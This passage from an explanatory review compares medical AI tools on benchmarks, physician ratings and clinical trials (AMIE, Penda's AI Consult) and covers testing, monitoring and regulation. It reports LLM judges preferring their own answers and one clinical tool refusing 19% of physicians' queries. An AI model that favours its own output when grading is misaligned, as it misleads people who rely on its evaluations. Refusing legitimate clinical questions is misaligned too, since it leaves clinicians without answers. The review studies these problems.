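| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 47.0 |

When the project sorted the same conversations by stage of care instead, GPT-6 Astra's lowest score was 61.4. Its overall score must therefore be at least 61.4, so this general-purpose model scored higher than the clinical product that led in April. All ten models were better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions. Most models missed criteria about gathering or clarifying information more often than any others, the same weakness chatbots show when members of the public use them.

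HealthBench Professional is OpenAI's own test and may favor its models. GPT-6 Astra led the three models in every row of the table, but on PhysicianBench, which uses patient records, it completed 46% of cases while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 61%. This doesn't prove that HealthBench Professional is biased, because the two tests measure different skills, but it does show that a lead on that test may not carry over to other clinical work.

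### A study that favoured general-purpose models

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with the general-purpose models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all three of which could search. The journal also published the referees' criticisms and the team's replies in the *Peer Review File* (2026).

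The team used 500 MedQA exam questions, 500 HealthBench prompts and 100 real queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its secure version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians rated the answers to the clinicians' queries without knowing which system had produced them. Three physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results.

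| System | Average rating, 100 real queries | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

The general-purpose models also scored higher than the clinical tools on MedQA and HealthBench. On the real queries, all 12 physicians ranked the three models above both clinical tools. They agreed much less about individual answers. Their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although when they disagreed, their ratings usually differed by one point. The overall ranking is therefore more reliable than any single rating.

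The gap between the groups was less than half a point, and it doesn't necessarily reflect medical knowledge. OpenEvidence's lowest rating was 2.84 for clarity, which Vishwanath and colleagues interpret as a communication problem. If the overall rating is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three. Refusals may have lowered UpToDate's rating more than poor answers did. If the physicians gave each refusal the lowest possible rating, its remaining answers averaged about 3.7, slightly above Gemini's overall rating. Refusing may be right if the tool lacks evidence, but the clinician still gets no answer. The systems didn't differ significantly in how often physicians flagged answers for harmful content or made-up facts.

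OpenEvidence responded on LinkedIn with three objections, which Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, quotes:

- The general-purpose models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers.
- HealthBench rewards arbitrary choices of style. One OpenEvidence answer scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header.
- The first version of the paper used only these two flawed tests, and the team added the real queries after referees criticized it.

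The referees had already raised the first two concerns during peer review, and the team had responded. It acknowledged that models might have trained on MedQA or HealthBench, but the results fell into the same two groups on the NYU queries, which had never been public. This answers the first objection well, because memorized answers can't explain a lead on unseen questions.

The reply about HealthBench is weaker. The team first used one OpenAI model to grade the answers, then replaced it with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This reduces the influence of any one company, but all three graders were also among the models being compared, and neither clinical tool was used as a grader. One referee argued that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench only a supplement.

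The third objection is accurate but doesn't weaken the result, since authors often add evidence when referees ask for it. OpenEvidence's complaint about exam questions is also awkward because, as Kucharski recalls, the company had promoted its own perfect score on the US medical licensing exam a year earlier.

Another referee's criticism is harder to answer. The team queried the general-purpose models through APIs, which let one program send requests to another, but had to type questions into the clinical tools through a web browser because those tools lacked public APIs. Hidden instructions, length limits and formatting could therefore have differed. The team also queried the clinical tools in both late 2025 and February 2026, but the general-purpose models only in February, so some of the clinical tools' benchmark answers were probably several months older.

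### A study that favoured OpenEvidence

Feng and colleagues took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026 and compared its answers with those of three general-purpose models with web search on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. An LLM lightly reworded each question to protect privacy. Typical questions were whether oral fluconazole is safe in pregnancy and how soon after delivery to repeat a diabetes test.

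In all, 149 physicians from 36 states compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which systems had produced the answers. They rated one answer "much better" or "somewhat better" than the other, or the two "about equal", on accuracy and four other qualities. Two-thirds of the physicians were assigned to see only the text, and the rest also saw the citations.

The main result is the win difference:

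win difference = % of comparisons won − % of comparisons lost

A system's win difference is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, so ties count towards neither. For example, physicians comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 found OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time, GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7%, and the two about equal 40.3%. OpenEvidence's win difference was therefore 30.3 points. The study's headline figures average each system's results against its three rivals. A positive figure means that a system won more often than it lost, but it doesn't measure how much more often its answers were correct.

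| Accuracy win difference | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, text only | +24.7 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −21.1 |
| Counting only "much better" as a win | +9.6 | +2.8 | +0.2 | −12.6 |
| When the system's answer was the longer one | +35.9 | +7.1 | +6.1 | +2.1 |
| When it was the shorter one | +17.2 | −20.9 | −25.5 | −23.2 |
| HealthBench questions instead | +14.1 | −9.1 | −2.9 | −8.0 |

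OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, source quality and ease of checking. Among physicians who saw only the text of the answers, its largest lead was 38.8 points, for source quality. This is odd because they couldn't see the citations, so they must have judged the sources from the text alone. Among physicians who did see citations, the source-quality lead was 59.3 points, but the citations may also have helped some of them recognize OpenEvidence.

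OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, emailed the survey and paid the physicians. But the researchers have no affiliation with the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The researchers have published the questions, answers and ratings, so outsiders can check them.

The survey's low response rate is another concern, since only about 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the evaluation. People who like AI tools, or OpenEvidence in particular, may have been more willing to take part. About half of the graders had an OpenEvidence account, and they favoured its accuracy by 33.8 points. Graders without accounts also favoured it, by 22.6 points, so account holders can't explain the whole result.

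The physicians usually took about two minutes to read each pair of answers and give all five ratings. That isn't long enough to check many facts, so the accuracy ratings partly reflect whether an answer matched what the specialist already believed. Specialists are likely to notice a wrong drug or an outdated recommendation in their own field, but less likely to catch a wrong percentage from an unfamiliar trial.

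### How LLM judges differ from physicians

Feng and colleagues also tested whether LLMs could have replaced the physicians as raters. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers, again without names, and asked for the same five ratings.

The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau. Four systems can form six pairs, and tau compares how two graders order each pair:

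tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Judge | Average agreement with physicians (tau) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 |
| All three combined | −0.067 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 |

GPT-5.5 did worst as a judge largely because it preferred its own answers, especially for accuracy and usefulness, while the physicians had ranked those answers last. This tendency, called self-preference, can occur even when a judge doesn't know which answer is its own, because it may favour its own style or accept its own errors as correct. The judges also expressed stronger preferences than the physicians did.

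These averages come from rankings of only four systems. The judges also used minimal reasoning, and might do better with more. The physicians didn't agree closely with one another either. The three models combined agreed with the physicians less than Gemini alone did.

*No-Harm-Jury*, which proposed replacing physicians with a panel of LLMs, shows how differently such judges can behave. Five small and medium-sized models scored 2,849 answers to exam and research questions from 0 to 1 for each of seven kinds of harm. The panel marked an answer as critical if the median of the five models' scores for any kind of harm was 0.4 or more.

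Gemma 3, the strictest juror, gave an average score of 0.158, more than twice the 0.072 from Ministral, the most lenient. Ministral had also written all the answers. Because the jurors scored no other model's answers, the study can't separate self-preference from general leniency. Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, scored factual harm at 40% of the panel's average but was stricter than average about psychological and economic harm. The highest correlation between any two jurors' scores was 0.53.

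Using the median keeps one or two mistaken jurors from skewing the result, but it can also hide a danger to the patient that only a minority of jurors detected. Suppose an answer leaves out the kidney warning, and the jurors score its factual harm at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Two jurors detected a serious problem, but the median is 0.2, so the answer passes.

These weaknesses matter most when an LLM judge has to decide which answer is medically better. In NOHARM and HealthBench, physicians have already made most of the medical judgments, and the LLM judge checks whether an answer contains the actions or statements they listed. Feng and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against open-ended LLM grading than against LLM grading with a good rubric.

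### Why the rankings conflict

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of real questions | A hospital's GPT system | OpenEvidence | Primary-care doctors' messages to specialists |
| Graders | 12 physicians, one answer at a time | 149 physicians, pairs of answers in their own specialty | LLM judge with a list of actions that physicians had rated |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Browser, by hand | API | Not compared here |
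| Better result | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |

In both June studies, the tool that performed best resembled the product from which the real questions were taken. Clinicians may learn what each tool does well and bring it those kinds of questions. Someone who wants a guideline recommendation might open OpenEvidence, while someone with a broader or less clearly defined request might use the hospital's GPT. Feng and colleagues also removed follow-up questions and requests to translate, summarize or write documents, which left the kind of question OpenEvidence was designed to answer.

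But the questions can't fully explain why the results differ, because both studies also used HealthBench. General-purpose models did better when LLM judges applied its rubrics, while OpenEvidence did better when physicians compared pairs of answers. The studies used different samples of HealthBench and different versions of most systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the grading method, but they do suggest that results depend on the graders as well as the questions.

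According to Feng and colleagues, the 12 physicians who graded answers in the first study came from a single institution and weren't known to be specialists in each question's subject. A specialist might value a precise recommendation that a generalist finds hard to follow, which could help explain OpenEvidence's low rating for clarity. The rating method also differs. Two answers can both deserve 4 out of 4 when a physician reads them separately, but one may be clearly better when the physician compares them side by side.

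**Versions and interface.** Newer general-purpose models can't explain why OpenEvidence did better in the second study, since stronger models should have made it do worse by comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested in both studies, had the highest rating in the first, but OpenEvidence outperformed it in the second. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but it has no public version number to check. The API may also have returned cleaner text than the browser did. Feng and colleagues chose the API to avoid formatting problems and cut-off answers.

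GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which probably explains much of why it ranked last. When its answer was longer, it won on accuracy about as often as it lost. Length explains much less of OpenEvidence's success, because OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter. A referee suggested that Vishwanath and colleagues match the length or format of answers across systems, which would have tested whether length affected the results in their study too.

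OpenAI's product came first on OpenAI's own test, and OpenEvidence came first in a survey that OpenEvidence ran. That doesn't make either result false, but companies can choose which studies to support and when to publish. Vishwanath and colleagues tested products from competing companies on questions from their own hospital's GPT system. Gemini came first rather than GPT-5.2, which suggests that the questions didn't favour GPT in particular.

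NOHARM adds useful evidence because its questions came from neither OpenEvidence nor a chatbot. It supports the view that clinical tools have an advantage when a doctor needs a complete management plan. However, only the general-purpose models needed a special prompt to do their best on NOHARM, so part of this advantage may come from built-in instructions that a hospital could give to any model.

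NOHARM also doesn't score clarity, so an answer could contain all the right actions and still get a low clarity rating from a clinician. That could explain why NOHARM's results differ from those of the first June study, but not why the two June studies differ from each other, because the physicians in the second found OpenEvidence's answers both more useful and more accurate.

The source of the questions and changes to OpenEvidence or its interface seem the most likely reasons for the reversal, with grading also contributing. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so the results don't support a general claim that either clinical tools or general-purpose models are better.

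### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fairer study would draw its questions from several sources, including some that no competitor owns, and report results separately for each one. It would query every system in the same week, through the same kind of interface and with the same instructions. Several specialists recruited by an independent group would grade each answer. Any LLM judge would come from a company with no product in the test.

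Researchers could account for answer length by letting each system write as it normally does and then also comparing answers of similar length, as Feng and colleagues did in part. Forcing every system to write 200 words would remove a real difference between products, since a busy physician may prefer a short answer.

Even this study would show only which product gave better answers. A product combines a model, instructions, search software and a collection of sources, and OpenEvidence might win because of any of them. To find out which part helps, researchers would need to run the same model in several set-ups:

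| Set-up | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| The model alone | Starting point |
| With instructions for clinical questions | Better prompting |
| With open web search as well | Access to current information |
| With licensed medical sources in place of the open web | Better sources |
| With calculators and drug databases as well | Specialized tools |

If the second set-up scored almost as well as the last, a hospital could get most of the benefit from a good prompt. If the large improvement came with the fourth set-up, the licensed sources would be worth paying for.

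OpenAI's comparison on HealthBench Professional comes closest to this so far. The same model, GPT-5.4, scored 10.9 points higher in ChatGPT for Clinicians than on its own. But the product adds several features at once, and The Decoder notes that the way OpenAI built the test could also account for some of the gain. Outside researchers can't run the full experiment on OpenEvidence or UpToDate unless the companies let them change the underlying model and turn features off. Vishwanath and colleagues cite this lack of access as the reason they couldn't explain why the clinical tools did worse in their study.

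## Testing before and after clinical use

Even a fair comparison would rank products only by their answers. Before a hospital adopts the top-ranked product, it also needs to know how often that product could seriously hurt someone and what clinicians do with its advice.

### A sequence of tests

Ahn ranks clinical evidence by how close the agent came to affecting a patient. Demonstrations and tests on old or invented cases are furthest away, followed by silent tests on current patients, studies in working clinics, and finally deployments that change care. Ahn also argues that agents that can do more without approval need more evidence. The eight stages below build on that ranking, but most come from separate studies, and no published framework sets them out in this form.

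| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use and the user | Which people, questions and tools the tests must cover | Whether the agent works |
| Test retrieval, tools and answers separately | Which part fails | Whether the parts work together |
| Use real questions from the intended setting | How well the agent answers what users ask | What users do with the answers |
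| Introduce tool faults | Whether the agent notices missing or wrong data | How often such faults happen in practice |
| Have experts grade answers, weighted by harm | How often the advice could do severe harm if someone followed it | Whether anyone would follow it |
| Run silently beside normal care | How the agent does with current patients and records | How its advice changes care |
| Run a prospective trial | Effects on decisions, and perhaps on health | Rare harms, other settings and later versions |
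| Monitor after release | New faults and rare harms | What would have happened without the agent |

Developers can easily skip the first stage, defining the agent's intended use, but the later stages depend on it. Testers can't choose a representative set of cases for an agent described only as one that "answers health questions". If the agent is described as advising adults on over-the-counter medicines, in English, using their medication lists, testers know to include cases of people who take lisinopril and a diuretic. The FDA's guidance for developers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends naming the intended user, the patient population and the information the software needs.

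Many researchers also don't test a system's parts separately. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 evaluations of medical systems that use retrieval. Only 30% tested the retriever on its own, 26% checked whether answers were faithful to the retrieved text, and 29% formally tested safety. In 89% of the evaluations, all the testing took place away from clinical work.

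Developers can copy existing methods for the next three stages. Feng and colleagues showed how to collect and grade physicians' real questions, MedToolFault provides a way to introduce tool faults, and NOHARM weights errors by their possible harm.

In a silent test, the agent processes current cases, but nobody involved in the patient's care sees its output. Reviewers later compare its advice with what the clinicians did. Brodeur and colleagues included a small version of this in their clinic study of AMIE, Google's conversational agent. AMIE wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers withheld from both the patient and the clinician. Physicians who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

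A conversational agent is hard to test silently because someone has to answer its questions. AMIE could write its plans only because patients had chatted with it first. An agent that reads records or answers clinicians' typed questions is easier to test this way.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose experts grade 300 independent answers and find no severe errors. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the probability that n answers contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

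(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

| Independent cases without a severe error | Rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single severe error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

Whether a 1% rate of severe errors is acceptable depends partly on how many people use the tool. At OpenEvidence's reported volume of nearly 27 million consultations a month, that rate would mean about 270,000 answers with severe errors each month. Nothing suggests that the product's rate is that high, but a test of 300 cases with no severe errors couldn't rule it out.

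The formula also works only if the test cases resemble those the agent will get in use. If testers leave out people with weak kidneys, even 30,000 cases without an error won't show that the ibuprofen advice is safe for them.

### Variants, subgroups and languages

Testers can produce a large number of cases cheaply by changing the patient's sex or rewording the question. These variants count for less than new cases because an agent that misunderstands an illness will probably get most versions of that case wrong. A standard correction estimates how many independent cases the variants are worth:

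effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each case. The correlation ρ is 0 if the results for different versions are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

The triage test of ChatGPT Health used 960 versions of 60 cases. If ρ, the correlation between results for versions of the same case, were 0.5, the 960 versions would provide about as much information as 113 independent cases. If ρ were 1, they would provide only as much as 60. Even if the test found no errors, the true error rate could then be as high as about 2.7% or 5%, respectively, instead of the 0.3% limit for 960 independent cases. The actual errors were heavily clustered, with asthma accounting for most of the under-triaged emergencies. Variants are still the right way to find out whether a patient's race or a friend's comment changes the advice.

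An average can also hide a group for whom the agent works badly. Suppose it makes severe errors in 1% of 900 English answers and 15% of 100 Spanish ones. The overall rate is 2.4%, which greatly understates the risk at a clinic with mostly Spanish-speaking patients. Similarly, if a test finds no severe errors in 300 cases but only 30 are in Spanish, the true error rate in Spanish could still be about 10%.

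Testers need to choose in advance which patient groups matter, collect enough cases from each, and report each group's results separately. For an agent that gives advice on medicines, those groups should include older people and people with kidney disease.

### A supervised study in a clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with 100 adults at an academic primary-care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician received the transcript and a summary beforehand. All the patients used AMIE, so there was no comparison group.

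A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and could stop it for any of four reasons:

- The patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation was causing the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment to review the transcripts and check that the supervision worked.

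The supervisors never stopped a conversation, but they added remarks three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as still to come. Counting only the stops therefore understates what the supervisors contributed.

None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but by the 3/n rule the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also a fairly low-risk group. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Participants needed a computer and had English listed as their main language. The study therefore can't show how safely AMIE would handle an emergency or an unsupervised conversation with a member of the public.

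Eight weeks later, physicians reviewed the charts of the 98 patients who had attended their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. The blinded reviewers found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and the clinicians'. But the clinicians had examined the patients, and many had read AMIE's transcript, so this comparison doesn't measure AMIE against doctors working alone.

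In the study, clinicians who had been able to review AMIE's output said in 57% of their 44 surveys that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study has no evidence that AMIE improved patients' health, because nobody knows how the same patients would have done without it.

### A trial in routine care

One of the largest randomized trials of an LLM assistant in routine care took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Their assistant, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o and, unlike a question-answering agent, gave feedback without being asked. When a clinical officer finished typing in a field such as the diagnosis or medicines, AI Consult reviewed the notes and returned a green, yellow or red signal. The officer had to open and acknowledge a red alert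 before continuing but could then ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI.

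Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran the randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

| Effect on | Measure | Result with AI Consult |
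|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the notes | Appropriate diagnosis | Better (odds ratio 1.74) |
| Decisions in the notes | Appropriate treatment plan | Better (odds ratio 1.71) |
| Prescribing | Correct use of antibiotics for fever | No clear difference (42%, against 46% without it) |
| Health | Treatment failure | No clear difference (2.2%, against 2.0%) |
| Health | Death or admission to hospital | No clear difference (14 patients, against 17) |

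The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The direction probably changed because the patients were spread so unevenly. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the plausible range was from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

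Experts rated decisions as better with AI Consult, but patients' health did not clearly improve. One reason is that few treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. The experts also judged decisions from notes that AI Consult had helped to shape, so some of the gain may have been in the writing rather than the care. The prescribing results fit that explanation, although they cover far fewer patients.

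An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the clinical officers followed it fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel considered the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. Physicians in the NOHARM experiment similarly left out good recommendations.

The trial found no serious harm that reviewers attributed to AI Consult, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that it was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. The patients were also mostly young, with only 136 of the 9,347 in the main analysis over 55, so the trial provides little evidence about safety for someone like a 74-year-old with weak kidneys.

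Penda's earlier safety audit was too small to rule out occasional unsafe advice. In 2024, its staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases that used the first version of the tool. One had too little documentation to assess, and they found nothing unsafe in the other 99. In the later trial, the panel judged 1.1% of the advice in red alerts unsafe and another 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two reviews aren't directly comparable, because the tool had changed and the later figures cover only red alerts. But if 1.1% of outputs were unsafe, a random sample of 99 would contain none about a third of the time.

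Some of the problems were unrelated to the quality of the advice. During testing, Korom and colleagues found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another review of unfinished notes, which produced another red alert. Clinicians caught in this loop could have started ignoring alerts. Experts would not have found it by grading individual answers.

### When the product changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. In the AMIE study, the conversations became too slow after 50 patients, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss in quality, which is plausible, but with only 50 conversations per model, the true rate of stopped conversations could still be as high as about 6% for each, even though none were stopped.

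An agent can also get worse while its model stays the same. A rebuilt index might rank an article about back pain above the kidney warning on the ibuprofen label. An updated drug database might start returning an empty list instead of an error for an unrecognized product. Access settings can also go wrong. During the Penda trial, a configuration error briefly gave AI Consult to some clinical officers who were supposed to work without it.

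After any change to the agent, developers should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine every answer that got worse. Suppose a new model corrects 30 errors in 1,000 cases and introduces 20. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but the update is a bad one if the new errors include a missing kidney warning. Developers also need some new cases each time, because they may have adjusted the agent to do well on the old ones.

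To help explain a change, an audit log should record the tool calls and their results, the citations (as Ahn recommends), and the versions of the model, instructions, index and tools. It should also include the exact text that the agent retrieved, since a web page may later change. For a clinical tool, the log should also record whether the clinician followed the advice.

There is no single agreed list of events that should trigger retesting, but these are sensible ones:

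- a new model, set of instructions, retriever, corpus or tool
- a revised guideline or new drug warning on a subject the agent covers
- a new country, language or group of users
- a confirmed severe error
- a sudden change in failed tool calls, refusals or the share of advice that clinicians reject

The amount of retesting should depend on what changed. A new drug database requires testing the lookups and a sample of full answers, while a new model requires repeating nearly every test except the trial. A hospital that buys its agent may not know when the vendor changes it, especially if the product has no public version number. The hospital can use the contract to require notice of changes, and it can run a fixed set of questions every week to catch unannounced ones.

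Monitoring can't rely on complaints alone, because people rarely notice what an answer left out. Experts should also review a random sample of answers, with extra cases from high-risk groups. Public chatbots are particularly hard to monitor because the company usually doesn't learn what happened to the user. The AMIE researchers could check medical charts, and the Penda researchers followed up with patients, but a woman who went to hospital with kidney failure might never go back and tell the chatbot.

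### US rules

In the United States, the rules depend heavily on who receives the advice. Under the FDA's guidance of January 29, 2026, software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as the patient's history, individual test results and guidelines.
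3. It supports the professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A tool that shows a doctor the interaction between ibuprofen and lisinopril, with a link to the current label, would probably qualify. Software that predicts a heart attack or other cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours would not, because the doctor may have no time to check its reasoning. The guidance isn't legally binding but describes how the agency interprets the law.

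The January revision also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives only one recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will not enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The fourth criterion is based on the assumption that a professional who can check a recommendation is protected from a bad one. The FDA warns that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, particularly under time pressure. The physicians who gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one did so even though they had time to read the passages. The exemption may therefore protect patients less than it appears to.

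Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the FDA's definition of a device, even if a doctor could get the same advice from an exempt tool. The agency chooses not to enforce the requirements for some lower-risk products. The maker's intended use also matters. Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) points out that OpenAI presents ChatGPT Health as a wellness tool by disclaiming its use for diagnosis or treatment. The Petrie-Flom Center's opinion article *AI in Medicine* argues that the FDA therefore leaves the service unregulated despite real risks to users. A woman who asks whether she can take ibuprofen probably won't see much difference between wellness information and treatment advice.

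The FDA has cleared at least one product in which patients talk to an LLM. UpDoc, which helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin, was cleared in December 2025, and McGuireWoods reports that the company calls it the first of its kind. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the LLM only handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor.

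Broader rules may follow. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper doesn't change the rules by itself. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's plan to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a mistake would be. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026).

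### EU and UK rules

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers a piece of software also depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, but the regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent organization called a notified body must assess it before sale. The regulation normally does not cover a program that only searches a library of documents, but it is much more likely to cover an agent that applies those documents to a particular patient.

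The EU's AI Act adds requirements for record-keeping, risk management and human oversight for AI devices that a notified body has to assess. As of December 2026, these requirements don't apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028.

Great Britain regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Software counts as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, while software that only gives general health information usually doesn't. The 2002 rules put much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can certify their own products, but the MHRA has planned to move some of it into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have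 had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

In all three systems, a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside device law because its maker doesn't present it as a medical product, even if millions of people use it as one. An agent may therefore reach the public without any of the tests above.

### Reporting guidelines

Readers can judge a test only if the researchers describe it fully. Reporting guidelines list what a paper should include, and three are especially relevant to medical agents.

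| Guideline | Type of study | What researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| CHART (2025) | Tests of chatbots that give health advice | The model and version, the prompts, the dates of the queries, whether each question began a new chat, and how graders defined a good answer |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Development or testing of LLMs in healthcare | The intended use, the source and dates of the data, how the researchers processed outputs, who graded them, and the degree of human oversight |
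| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use of AI decision support with real patients | The users and their training, how the tool fits into care, whether users follow its advice, errors and harms, and any changes to the system during the study |

Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM. They also described the supervision and the change of model, which is the kind of detail that DECIDE-AI requires. If they had not reported the change of model, a reader would assume that all 100 patients had used the same system.

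Researchers can't always report fully on commercial products. Under CHART, they should report the model version, but those testing OpenEvidence can give only the date. The guidelines also don't set a passing standard for products. Researchers could follow CHART perfectly, test only 50 easy questions and find no severe errors, but by the 3/n rule, the true rate of severe errors on similar questions could still be as high as about 6%.
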